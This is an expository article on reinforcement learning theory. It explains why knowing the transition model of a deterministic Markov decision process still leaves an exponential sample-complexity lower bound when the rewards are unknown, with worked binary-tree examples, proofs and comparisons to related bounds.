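# Why knowing the transition model does not make reinforcement learning easy: unknown rewards in deterministic Markov decision processes

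## What does the learner know, and what must it still find out?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a program, called the agent or learner, can learn by trial and error to make good sequences of decisions. The learner takes an action, sees what happens, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Most of the theory models this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the next state for each state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action.

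In the classical theory of MDPs, the decision maker knows the transition rule and the rewards and only needs to compute a good plan. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual account of reinforcement learning, in which the agent does not know the dynamics of its environment at first and has to learn about them by interacting with it. Knowing the transition rule from the start would not necessarily make the problem easy, because the learner may still have to find out the rewards.

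Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, constructed problems in which the learner knows exactly where every action leads but still needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task. These problems are deterministic Markov decision processes (MDPs), meaning each action in each state leads to one fixed next state. The only thing the learner doesn't know is the reward function.

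### A tree with four leaves

In the smallest version of their construction, the learner starts in state s0 and has two actions, a1 and a2. One leads to s1 and the other to s2. From s1 and s2, the same two actions lead to four end states, or leaves: s3, s4, s5 and s6. The step from s2 to s5 gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
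| s0 | a1 | s1 | 0 | 0 |
| s0 | a2 | s2 | 0 | 1 |
| s1 | a1 | s3 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 | a2 | s4 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | a1 | s5 | 1 | 1 |
| s2 | a2 | s6 | 0 | 0 |

The last column holds the optimal action value, Q*: the total reward the learner gets by taking that action in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The easiest way to fill it in is from the bottom up. Taking a1 in s2 pays 1 and nothing follows, so its value is 1. Taking a2 in s0 pays nothing by itself, but it leads to s2, where the best action is worth 1, so its value is 1 too. For any deterministic MDP the rule is

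Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + max over a' of Q*(s', a'),

where r is the reward function and s' is the state that a leads to from s. After the last step there is nothing to add. This backward calculation is a simple case of dynamic programming, and it takes no trials at all if the rewards are known.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. An episode is one run from s0 to a leaf. The horizon H is the length of an episode, which in these trees is the number of levels of states. Here H is 3. Du and colleagues number the levels from 0 to H-1, so a tree with H levels has 2^(H-1) leaves and 2^H - 1 states in all. Actions at a leaf give no reward, so only H-1 of the learner's choices matter. A trajectory is the record of one episode, such as s0, a2, reward 0, s2, a1, reward 1, s5. The total reward in this example is 1, the maximum for any episode.

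Since policies may be random, a policy's value is its expected total reward. A policy that flips a fair coin at every state reaches s5 with probability 1/4, so its value is 1/4. A policy is epsilon-optimal if its value is within epsilon of the best possible. The coin-flipping policy falls 3/4 short, so it is not 1/2-optimal. A policy that always goes to s2 and flips a coin there has value 1/2, which is exactly 1/2 short, so it is 1/2-optimal. The optimality gap rho, used later, is the smallest loss in Q* from choosing a non-optimal action. Here rho is 1, because the wrong action loses 1 in s0 and s2, and both actions are equally good in s1.

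Without its last two columns, the table shows what a learner knows when it has the transition model but not the rewards. It knows how to reach every leaf, but not which one gives the reward. With four leaves, it needs at most three trials to find it, because after three zeros only one leaf is left. With 21 levels, an episode still involves only twenty choices between two actions, but there are 1,048,576 leaves.

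### Three kinds of access

The number of trials a learner needs depends on what it may do in each trial. Du and colleagues distinguish three forms of access to an MDP, ordered from weakest to strongest.

Under ordinary interaction, the learner starts each episode at s0, chooses actions, and observes the resulting states and rewards. To find out what a1 does in s2, it must first reach s2, and at first it doesn't know that a2 leads there.

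A generative model is a simulator that the learner can start from any state and action. For example, the learner can try a1 in s2 directly and get back the next state, s5, and the reward. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a simulator appeals to theorists because it separates learning from exploration, which lets them study how much information learning itself requires.

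Known-transition access gives the learner more than a generative model, which *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) calls "perhaps the strongest possible access to the MDP". The learner can go to any state, as with a generative model, and it also has the whole transition rule before the first trial. Only the reward is unknown. The same paper also studies an intermediate case, the local simulator, which can restart only from states that the learner has already seen.

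One form of access is stronger than another if a learner that has it can imitate the weaker one. The thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) orders a larger collection of access protocols by this test. A learner that knows the transitions can imitate an ordinary learner by starting at s0, looking up where each chosen action leads, and asking only for the reward.

This is why a lower bound proved for the strongest form of access also holds for the two weaker forms. Suppose an algorithm could solve every 21-level tree by ordinary interaction in 1,000 trajectories. A learner with known transitions could run the same algorithm, supplying it with the looked-up states and the observed rewards, and would also finish in 1,000 trajectories. So a proof that no learner with known transitions can solve every such tree in 1,000 trajectories also rules out that algorithm. The same reasoning applies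 to algorithms that use a generative model.

An algorithm that succeeds through ordinary interaction also succeeds with a simulator (a generative model), but one that relies on a simulator may have no equivalent without it. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) describes a class of problems that a learner can solve efficiently with a simulator but needs exponentially many samples to solve through ordinary interaction. The kind of access therefore matters, and hardness is most difficult to prove for a learner with the strongest access.

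One query to a generative model returns a single step, while a trajectory contains up to H steps, so the number of queries and the number of trajectories can differ by a factor of H. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat the two as equivalent up to that factor. In the 21-level tree the factor is 21, which is small compared with the million leaves.

### What counts as easy

Du and colleagues study sample complexity, the number of trajectories or queries a learner needs to find a near-optimal policy, regardless of how much computation it uses. A problem can require few samples and still take too much computation to solve. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) describes deterministic MDPs that a learner can solve with polynomially many queries, although no randomized algorithm can solve them in polynomial time unless the complexity classes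 NP and RP are equal, which few computer scientists believe. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) points to well-studied settings where the first algorithms with polynomial sample complexity had to solve intractable optimization problems. A faster computer does not reduce the number of samples a learner needs, because the learner cannot calculate the reward at a leaf it has not tried.

Whether a problem is easy also depends on how difficulty is measured. Much of the older theory measures sample complexity against the number of states, S, and the number of actions, A. On that measure, an unknown reward function adds very little difficulty. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, explain why in a footnote: if the rewards are deterministic, the learner can query every state-action pair once. This takes S times A extra samples,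 a lower-order term compared with the number needed to learn the transitions. They therefore assume known rewards. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, had made the same simplification because learning transitions usually dominates the sample complexity, and theorists still make it. For example, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes rewards as known in order to isolate the sample complexity of learning the dynamics.

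The footnote is correct, but a number of queries that is modest relative to the number of states can still be enormous for a task of twenty decisions. The 21-level tree has 2,097,151 states with two actions each, so querying every action in every state once takes more than four million queries, or about one million if the learner knows that only steps into a leaf can give a reward.

Problems such as board games and robot control have far too many states for a learner to visit each one. The learner therefore relies on a feature map, a given function that turns each state and action into a vector of d numbers. If the value of an action is close to a weighted sum of those numbers, the learner has only d weights to find at each level of the tree, instead of a separate value for every state, and what it learns in one state carries over to others. Kane and colleagues describe the goal as learning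 from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with d and does not increase with the number of states.

From here on, a problem is easy if some algorithm solves it with a number of trials polynomial in H and d, regardless of how many states there are. For example, when the number of levels rises from 21 to 22, the polynomial H cubed grows from 9,261 to 10,648, while the number of leaves doubles from 1,048,576 to 2,097,152.

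### What a lower bound asserts

There is no MDP among these trees on which every algorithm fails, so the exponential lower bound does not single one out. In the four-leaf example, an "algorithm" that ignores all evidence and always recommends a2 followed by a1 succeeds with no trials, but it fails if the reward is at any of the other three leaves.

For this reason lower bounds concern families of problems. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give the usual form, which is that for any algorithm that returns an epsilon-optimal policy with at least a stated probability, the family contains an MDP on which the algorithm needs at least a certain number of episodes. The MDP is chosen after the algorithm is fixed, so different algorithms may have different bad MDPs. For example, a learner that tests leaves from left to right does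 badly when the reward is at the far right, while one that tests them from right to left does badly when the reward is at s3.

Du and colleagues ask for a 1/2-optimal policy with probability 0.9, so that a lucky guess does not count as a solution. An algorithm that picks one leaf of the 21-level tree at random and recommends the path to it will be right less than once in a million attempts.

An exponential lower bound describes the worst case, which can be a poor guide to ordinary problems. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, a different kind of worst-case bound, a number of samples that is always enough, was several orders of magnitude too pessimistic on a collection of test MDPs. An exponential lower bound still rules out any guarantee of polynomial learning from the family's stated assumptions alone, so such a guarantee needs a further assumption that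 excludes the bad cases.

### The claim

Earlier exponential lower bounds used MDPs with a huge number of states and no structure to help the learner. Du and colleagues gave the learner a feature map as well. Write delta for the approximation error, the largest gap between Q* and the best linear function of the features. Their theorem for value-based learning gives a family of deterministic MDPs with two actions, and features that predict Q* to within delta (in fact the action values of every policy, to the same accuracy), such that any algorithm meeting the 0.9 standard must sample at least a constant times

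min{ S, 2^H, exp(d · delta² / 16) }

trajectories. The first term agrees with the footnote about querying everything once: the bound never exceeds the order of the number of states. The third keeps the bound from growing exponentially when the features are accurate enough for their dimension. Once delta is at least of the order of the square root of H/d, the bound is exponential in H, as long as the state space is large enough to hold the tree. A companion theorem gives an exponential bound even when a linear function of the features picks out the best action in every state without error.

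Both theorems hold even when the learner has the complete transition model. Du and colleagues therefore conclude that the hardness is "not due to the difficulty of exploration in the standard sense", and that an unknown reward function is enough to make the problem exponentially difficult. Exploration in the standard sense means finding out how to reach the informative parts of an environment. A learner that knows the transitions can reach any leaf of the tree on its first attempt, so it doesn't have this problem. It still has to try leaves to find the one that has the reward, and whether that search also counts as exploration is debatable.

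## What difficulty does a known transition model remove?

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) gives a simple example in which knowing the transitions seems to save the learner half a million trials.

### A chain of twenty states

The example is a row of N states, numbered 0 to N-1. The learner starts each episode in state 0 and has N steps. One action moves it forward one state and the other moves it back one state, or leaves it in place if it is in state 0. Once it reaches state N-1, it stays there. Every action in state N-1 gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives 0. To get any reward, the learner has to go forward N-1 times in a row, which leaves it one step in the last state.

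Suppose the learner knows none of this and starts with an estimated value of 0 for every action. Two popular ways to explore are epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, and Boltzmann exploration, which always chooses at random but favours actions with higher estimates. Until the learner receives its first reward, all the estimates are 0, so both methods choose actions at random. The chance of N-1 forward moves in a row is 1 in 2^(N-1), so the first success takes 2^(N-1) episodes on average, or 524,288 episodes with 20 states.

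A learner that knows the transitions has a list of 2N state-action pairs to test. It can walk to state x in x steps and try either action there. Even if it uses a whole episode to test each pair, it finishes in 2N = 40 episodes. It actually needs fewer, because a single walk to the far end tests 20 of the 40 pairs and, in this example, finds the reward.

However, this comparison overstates the value of the transition model, because random wandering is a poor way to explore. A learner that knows only that the transitions are deterministic can keep a map of the states it has found. In each episode, it can walk to a state where it has not yet tried both actions and try a new one. Every episode then covers at least one new state-action pair, so this learner also finishes within 40 episodes. Wen and Van Roy suggest optimism as another remedy. If the learner starts with an estimate of 1 for every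 action, untried actions look attractive, and learning time grows only linearly with the number of states.

A learner can map the transitions of any deterministic MDP with a modest number of states. Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022), in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs*, note that this takes at most SAH episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon. The factor H is there because they let the transitions change from step to step. After mapping, the learner can do whatever it would have done if it had known the model from the start, so knowing the transitions saves at most SAH episodes.

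### Measuring noisy rewards

In the chain, one visit to a state-action pair reveals its reward. If rewards are noisy, the learner has to visit each pair many times and average what it observes. The amount of experience this takes is easy to work out for a tabular problem, meaning one with few enough states to list. Assume that the learner knows the deterministic transitions, that each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and that its mean depends only on the state and action.

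The learner looks up a route to each pair it can reach, follows the route m times, and averages the m rewards it sees there. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far off the average can be. The probability that it misses the true mean by more than t is at most

2 exp(-2mt²).

An episode has H steps, so errors can add up H times. To keep the total under control, the learner aims for t = epsilon/(2H), and the probability of a miss becomes at most 2 exp(-m · epsilon² / (2H²)). There are SA pairs. If p is the failure probability that the learner will accept overall, it is enough for each pair to fail with probability at most p/(SA). Solving for m gives

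m = 2H² ln(2SA/p) / epsilon²

visits per pair, rounded up.

The learner then plans by dynamic programming, using the estimated rewards as if they were the true ones. For any policy, the estimated total reward is within H · epsilon/(2H) = epsilon/2 of the truth. The policy that the learner picks may look better than it is by epsilon/2, and the best policy may look worse than it is by epsilon/2. The learner therefore loses at most epsilon. Spending one episode per visit, it needs at most

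2SAH² ln(2SA/p) / epsilon²

episodes, which is polynomial in S, A and H.

A polynomial number of episodes can still be large. For a noisy version of the 20-state chain, with epsilon = 1/2 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 21,391 visits per pair and 855,640 episodes in all, more than random wandering needed without noise. With 40 states, the formula gives about 7.6 million episodes, while random wandering takes about 550 billion. The formula also gives more episodes than necessary, because it counts one useful reward per episode when a walk along the chain collects twenty.

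Tirinzoni and colleagues remove much of this waste. They let both the rewards and the transitions change from step to step, so the learner may have SAH separate mean rewards to estimate. The simple procedure would then need on the order of SAH³/epsilon² episodes. Their algorithm needs only about SAH²/epsilon², ignoring logarithms, because it chooses episodes that pass through many poorly measured pairs. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case, even though the learner knows every transition and needs the episodes only because the rewards are noisy.

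### Unknown transitions, with the reward supplied later

The opposite problem is to learn the transitions without seeing any rewards. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) studies a demanding form of it. The learner first explores an MDP with random transitions, seeing states but no rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to find a near-optimal policy using only the data it has already collected. The data must be good enough for every possible reward function.

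They proved that this takes on the order of S²AH²/epsilon² trajectories in the worst case. A learner that knows the reward function from the start needs on the order of SAH²/epsilon², a result they credit to Dann and Brunskill. So not knowing the reward function in advance multiplies the number of trajectories needed by S.

The extra S comes from the number of states that a single action can lead to. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 next states with equal probability, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. It has seen each next state about 10 times, give or take 3. If a reward function chosen beforehand gives a reward of 1 in half of those states, the learner's estimate of the action's value will typically be off by about 0.005. But if someone chooses the reward function afterwards and puts a reward of 1 on exactly the states the learner saw more often than expected, the small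 errors add up instead of cancelling, and the estimate is too high by about 0.125. Reducing that error to 0.005 would take over 600 times as many tries, and this multiple grows in proportion to the number of next states.

With one known reward function, the learner needs a single number for each state and action, the expected value of what comes next. To prepare for any reward function, it needs the whole probability distribution over next states. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound using a family of problems designed to require this. They start with one state whose actions lead to any of 2n final states with nearly equal probabilities. Learning these probabilities takes on the order of nA/epsilon² trajectories. They then place n such states at the end of a binary tree whose transitions the learner knows. The reward function given later can make any of the n states the one that matters,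 so the learner has to study all of them. Since n is proportional to S, the total is of order S²A/epsilon². Letting the final states give reward over many steps adds the factor H².

None of this applies to deterministic transitions, where trying an action once reveals the next state and there is no distribution to estimate. Deterministic transitions also remove a second problem, which is that some states in a random MDP are hard to reach whatever the learner does. Jin and colleagues give the example of a state that even the best policy reaches only once in a million episodes, and much of their analysis goes into showing that such states can be ignored. In a deterministic MDP, a learner that knows the transitions can either reach a given state every time or never reach it.

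In a deterministic MDP, rewards can be harder to learn than transitions, because the learner needs one visit to learn a transition but many to average out a noisy reward. This weakens the usual argument that learning the rewards adds little difficulty. Jin and colleagues argue that a good explorer has to visit every important state and action many times to learn the transitions, and that those visits are enough to learn the rewards too. Their argument is a good one when transitions are random.

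Work on regret shows a similar difference. Regret is the total reward a learner loses over all its episodes compared with the best fixed policy. In the adversarial version of the problem, the rewards (or losses) can change arbitrarily between episodes. For unknown transitions, *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret grows in proportion to S. For known transitions, *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) gives one whose regret has a leading term that grows with the square root of S, although the learner sees only the total loss of each episode. Bringing the average regret per episode below a fixed level therefore takes a number of episodes proportional to S² under the first guarantee and to S under the second. These guarantees are for particular algorithms, so part of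 the gap may come from the methods. Theorists are still working on the known-transition case, and *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) treats it as a standard setting, in which the learner knows the dynamics but sees only the rewards along its own path.

### When the candidate rewards are few

The problem in the example with 1,000 next states was that someone could fit the reward function to the learner's errors afterwards. That is much harder if the reward function must come from a limited list fixed before exploration starts. Jin and colleagues left open whether a number of episodes proportional to S, rather than S², is enough when a single reward function is fixed in advance but hidden until exploration ends.

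Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, trace the progress since then on this problem, now called reward-agnostic exploration. The number of reward functions in the list may be any polynomial in S, A and H. The first algorithm, from 2020, needed about H⁵SA/epsilon² episodes. In 2024, Li, Yan, Chen and Fan reduced the leading term to H³SA/epsilon², which is optimal when transitions can change from step to step, but their bound also has a second term, H⁶A⁴S⁴/epsilon. For a problem the size of the 20-state chain, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is larger unless epsilon is below about one in 500 million.

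Ridel and Cohen shrink the second term to H⁴AS²/epsilon, which by the same rough count stops dominating once epsilon is below 1/400. Earlier methods ran a separate learning algorithm many times, each time with a different artificial reward, to learn how to reach different parts of the MDP. Their method runs one algorithm once, with an artificial reward for each state-action pair that shrinks as the pair is visited more. This reward steers the learner toward the pairs it has visited least, and the learner can reuse all its data.

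The same paper shows that the harder, reward-free problem has sample complexity of order S²AH³/epsilon² when transitions can change from step to step, one factor of H more than the 2020 lower bound. The proof adapts the earlier construction by letting the learner wait in the starting state. The later reward function can then require the learner to leave at a particular step and go to a particular state, so it has to study each of the n states separately at a number of steps proportional to H.

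If both transitions and rewards can change from step to step, the leading terms compare as follows.

| Transitions | Rewards | Episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic, known | unknown, without noise | at most SAH |
| deterministic, known | unknown, noisy | SAH²/epsilon² |
| random, unknown | from a short list fixed in advance | SAH³/epsilon² |
| random, unknown | any function, supplied after exploration | S²AH³/epsilon² |

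If the deterministic transitions in the first two rows were unknown, the learner would need at most another SAH episodes.

### Easier and harder problems of the same size

These are worst-case figures, and two problems with the same S, A and H can require very different numbers of samples. For example, telling apart two rewards with means 0.9 and 0.1 takes far fewer samples than telling apart two with means 0.51 and 0.49. Bounds that depend on such details are called instance-dependent.

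Tranos and Proutiere (2021), in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, derived a lower bound on regret for deterministic MDPs with noisy rewards, in which the learner acts continuously instead of in episodes. In one of their examples, the reward depends only on the state, and the learner can always stay where it is. The bound is then the same as the classic Lai and Robbins bound for the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the learner picks repeatedly among several noisy options without having to navigate. Having to move between states therefore need not add to the regret in the long run, because a learner that can stay put can take its samples in long batches and move rarely.

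In episodic problems, the learner has to return to the start after each episode. Tirinzoni and colleagues measure the difficulty of these problems by the deterministic return gap. For a given state, action and step, the gap is the best possible total reward minus the best total reward of any policy that takes that action in that state at that step. If the gap is large, the learner can soon rule out the action there. The number of visits it needs is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the gap, or of epsilon if epsilon is larger.

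The four-leaf tree shows why the gap compares whole episodes. In s1 both actions are worth 0, so a learner that had to find the better one would never finish. But every path through s1 earns 0 and the best path earns 1. The return gap is therefore 1 for both actions, so the learner can rule out s1 without ranking its actions.

Because each episode passes through H steps, the number of episodes needed is smaller than the sum of all the required visits. Tirinzoni and colleagues calculate this number as a minimum flow, the smallest number of paths through the graph that gives every point its required visits. Their algorithm comes within a factor of about H² of this lower bound, again ignoring logarithms. They tested it on random problems with two states, two actions and three steps. Even at that size, learning the noisy rewards took hundreds to thousands of episodes. When epsilon was large,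 an older algorithm designed for the worst case was up to three times faster. When epsilon was small compared with the gaps, the new algorithm was faster by several orders of magnitude, because it could rule out bad actions without estimating their values precisely.

### The number of states

All of these episode counts grow with S. In the chain, S equals H, so a count polynomial in S is also polynomial in the length of the task. But in the binary tree, where every choice leads to a new state and no two paths meet, S is 2^H - 1. With 21 levels, epsilon = 1/2 and p = 0.1, the simple procedure for noisy rewards would take about 270 billion episodes.

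A better algorithm can't avoid this in general. The full version of *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) proves a worst-case lower bound of SAH² ln(1/(4p)) / (72 epsilon²) episodes, which holds for S as large as 2^(H/3). With H = 60 steps, A = 2 actions and S = 1,048,576 states, the bound is about 96 million episodes for epsilon = 1 and p = 0.1, even though the learner knows every transition. Wen and Van Roy had already judged algorithms that start with little or no prior knowledge to be "of limited practical import" for this reason, and designed their own algorithm to generalize across states.

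## Why can one hidden reward take exponentially many trials?

A single reward hidden at one leaf of a binary tree can take exponentially many trials to find, even if the rewards have no noise and the learner knows every transition. The proof is short, and every later argument about features builds on it.

### The tree and its numbering

Du and colleagues number the states level by level, from left to right, as in the four-leaf tree. Action a1 leads from state i to state 2i + 1, and a2 leads to state 2i + 2.

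This rule also gives the route to any leaf. An odd-numbered state i comes from state (i - 1)/2 by action a1, and an even-numbered one comes from state (i - 2)/2 by action a2. For example, the last step to s5 is a1 from s2, and the step before that is a2 from s0. In the 21-level tree, the leaves are numbered from 1,048,575 to 2,097,150, and twenty steps of this arithmetic give the route to any of them.

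The family of problems contains one MDP for each leaf, in which the step into that leaf gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0. The MDPs all have the same states, actions and transitions, so the learner only has to find out which one it is in.

An episode ends at one leaf, and its total reward shows whether the reward is there. If the total is 0, the learner can rule out only that leaf. A zero at s3 is no evidence for or against s4, even though the two leaves share a parent. The learner can't narrow the search by halves, because every step before the last gives 0 in either half of the tree. If it could ask which half contains the reward, then which half of that half, and so on, twenty questions would be enough to find one leaf among 1,048,576.

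### Guessing a hidden number

To count the trials exactly, Du and colleagues translate the problem into a guessing game they call index-query. Someone picks a whole number from 1 to n. The player guesses one number at a time, learns only whether each guess is right, and finally has to name the hidden number.

A player can use any algorithm that solves the tree problem to play this game. If we number the leaves from left to right, the hidden number 3 stands for a reward at s5 in the four-leaf tree. Whenever the algorithm finishes an episode at a leaf, the player guesses that leaf's number and gives the algorithm a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The player can supply all the algorithm's other observations because the transitions are known. An algorithm that needs T trajectories therefore gives the player a strategy that needs T guesses, so a lower bound on guesses is also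 a lower bound on trajectories.

### The proof

Suppose an algorithm, possibly randomised, makes at most T guesses and names the hidden number with probability at least 0.9, whatever the number is. The proof uses Yao's minimax principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977. Under this principle, for any probability distribution over problems, a randomised algorithm's worst-case performance is no better than the best deterministic algorithm's average performance.

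Suppose each of the n numbers is equally likely to be the hidden one. The algorithm is right with probability at least 0.9 for every number, so it is also right with probability at least 0.9 on average.

The next step is to remove the algorithm's own randomness. Suppose it tosses all its coins before the game and writes down the results, so that it is deterministic from then on. The success rate of 0.9 is an average over all possible lists of coin tosses, so at least one list does at least as well as the average. Using that list every time gives a deterministic algorithm that makes at most T guesses and is right for at least 0.9n of the n numbers.

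A deterministic algorithm always starts with the same guess. If that guess is wrong, its second guess is always the same too, because it has learned only that the first was wrong. The same is true of every later guess. The algorithm can adapt to the answers, but every answer before it succeeds is "wrong", so it works through a fixed list of at most T numbers.

If the hidden number is on the list, the algorithm finds it. If not, every guess is wrong and the algorithm has to name a number it has not tested. It names the same one every time, so this last answer is right for at most one hidden number. For example, with n = 10, an algorithm that guesses 4, 7 and 1 and then answers 9 is right for four hidden numbers and wrong for the other six. In general, T guesses cover at most T + 1 numbers, so

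T + 1 ≥ 0.9n.

Du and colleagues state the bound as 0.9n guesses because they count every number the algorithm never guesses as a failure and ignore its untested final answer. The difference matters only in very small trees. With four leaves, 0.9n is 3.6, which would mean four trials, but three are enough.

A tree with H levels has n = 2^(H-1) leaves, so 0.9n = (9/20) · 2^H. With 21 levels this is 943,718.4, so after allowing for the final guess the learner needs at least 943,718 trajectories. No larger lower bound is possible, because a learner that tests 943,718 leaves in random order and, if it finds no reward, recommends an untested leaf will succeed with probability just over 0.9 wherever the reward is.

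### Random policies and lower standards

The player has to name one number, whereas a learner in the tree returns a policy, which may choose actions at random. A policy's value is the probability that it reaches the rewarded leaf, so a 1/2-optimal policy must reach that leaf with probability at least 1/2. No policy can reach more than two leaves with that probability. A learner whose tests have all failed can therefore return a policy that reaches each of two untested leaves with probability 1/2, instead of betting on one, which lowers the bound for 21 levels from 943,718 to 943,717.

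Accepting a much worse policy barely reduces the number of trials. If the learner only needs a policy with value 1/100, it still needs 943,619 trials, because a policy can reach at most 100 leaves with probability 1/100 or more. Accepting a lower success probability reduces the number further, but only in proportion. A learner that has to succeed only half the time can stop after about 524,000 trials.

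The proof also shows that the bad cases are common. If the reward is equally likely to be at any leaf, an algorithm limited to 100,000 trials and one recommended leaf will find it less than 10% of the time, no matter how it chooses its trials.

The proof assumes that every leaf is equally likely to hold the reward, but in practice some leaves may be more likely than others. A learner with good reason to expect the reward at one of 1,000 particular leaves could test those first and would usually find it within 1,000 trials. But if it stopped there, it would fail whenever the reward was elsewhere.

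### What the count depends on

The following table gives the smallest number of trials with which a learner can recommend the right leaf with probability 0.9.

| Levels, H | Choices per episode | States | Leaves | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 10 | 2,047 | 1,024 | 921 |
| 21 | 20 | 2,097,151 | 1,048,576 | 943,718 |
| 31 | 30 | 2,147,483,647 | 1,073,741,824 | 966,367,641 |

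Adding ten levels multiplies the number of trials by about a thousand. The number of states grows just as fast, so the learner never needs more than about 0.45 trials per state. The bound is exponential in H but only linear in S, so it is consistent with the polynomial guarantees for problems with few states. More actions also widen the tree, and with three actions instead of two, a tree with 21 levels has about 3.5 billion leaves.

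Knowing the transition model does not save the learner any trials in this tree. All the MDPs in the family have the same transitions, so the model cannot help the learner tell one MDP from another. A learner without the model can try all 1,048,576 sequences of twenty actions in random order. Each sequence ends at a different leaf, so this learner tests new leaves as fast as one that has the model. In the chain of twenty states, by contrast, a huge number of action sequences pass through the same few states, and the model lets the learner avoid testing the same thing twice.

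The number of trials also depends on how rare the reward is. If 1,000 randomly chosen leaves of the 21-level tree each gave a reward of 1, a learner would need about 1,000 trials on average to find one.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The same tree appears in a paper about planning with a simulator, *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002). To choose an action, their algorithm calls the simulator several times for each action, then does the same from each state it gets back, down to a fixed depth. The number of calls doesn't depend on how many states the MDP has, but it is exponential in the depth.

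To show that this is unavoidable, Kearns and colleagues put a reward at a random leaf of a binary tree with deterministic transitions. They conclude that any near-optimal planner needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls. Their rewards are discounted, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor below 1, and their H is the number of steps after which a reward of 1 has shrunk to the permitted error. With a factor of 0.9 and a permitted error of 0.12, H is about 20, so the planner needs on the order of a million calls. Their proof consists of little more than the observation that the algorithm has to find the leaf. The index-query argument adds an exact count and a stated probability of success, and it applies to a learner that has the whole transition model.

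Du and colleagues themselves point to two later precursors. Both start from a multi-armed bandit with exponentially many options, or arms.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, embedded such a bandit in a problem that works like a combination lock. Each level has a good state and a bad state, which look identical to the learner. One action at each level keeps the learner in the good state, and any other action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. At the end, the learner gets a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + epsilon if every choice was correct, and with probability 1/2 otherwise. With K actions and H choices there are K^H combinations, and the learner gets no useful feedback until it has tried a complete combination. Finding the correct combination takes on the order of K^H/epsilon² trajectories. For two actions,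 twenty choices and epsilon = 0.1, their proof gives about 1.46 million trajectories for a learner that has to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

This lock has only 2H hidden states, and a learner that knew their transitions could read off every correct action except the last. But the learner can't see which state it is in, and the only useful record it has is the list of actions it has taken. If each list counts as a state, the lock becomes a tree with K^H complete paths. The transitions are then trivial, because each action just adds one entry to the list, and the reward function alone determines which actions are correct. In this form the lock is a noisy version of the tree that Du and colleagues use.

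Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give the learner a set of candidate value functions guaranteed to include Q*. In many learning problems, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 14 for a lock with two actions and twenty choices. But the set doesn't help in the lock, because it contains one candidate for each combination and the learner still has to find the correct one.

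The second precursor, *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017), directly uses a binary tree with fixed, deterministic transitions. Each leaf is one arm of the bandit and has its own distribution of random costs, while every earlier step has zero cost. In the worst case, any reinforcement learning algorithm has regret at least on the order of the square root of SN over N episodes. A learner therefore needs on the order of S/epsilon² episodes to bring its average regret per episode below epsilon.

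Sun and colleagues compared this with imitation learning, in which an expert helps the learner. Their expert reports Q* for both actions in every state the learner visits. At s0 this reveals which half of the tree contains the best leaf, which an ordinary trial cannot do. After each episode, the learner gets at least one more choice right, so in a 21-level tree it finds the best path within 20 episodes. Its total regret is at most of order ln S, which is about 14.6 for this tree.

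An expert is less useful if the learner can't ask it questions. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) uses a similar tree to prove a lower bound of order 2^H for non-interactive imitation learning. The tree's rewards are noisy, with a mean of 3/4 at one leaf and 1/2 everywhere else.

Both the 2016 and the 2017 constructions have noisy rewards. Du and colleagues removed the noise, and the number of trials is still exponential, so noise does not cause the difficulty.

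The result is hardly surprising, since nothing connects one leaf to another. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (Van Roy and Dong, 2019) describes the core of the problem as "finding a needle in a haystack" and states it without a tree. In this version, the learner chooses once among exponentially many actions, only one of which gives a reward. The tree only splits a choice among about a million actions into twenty choices between two.

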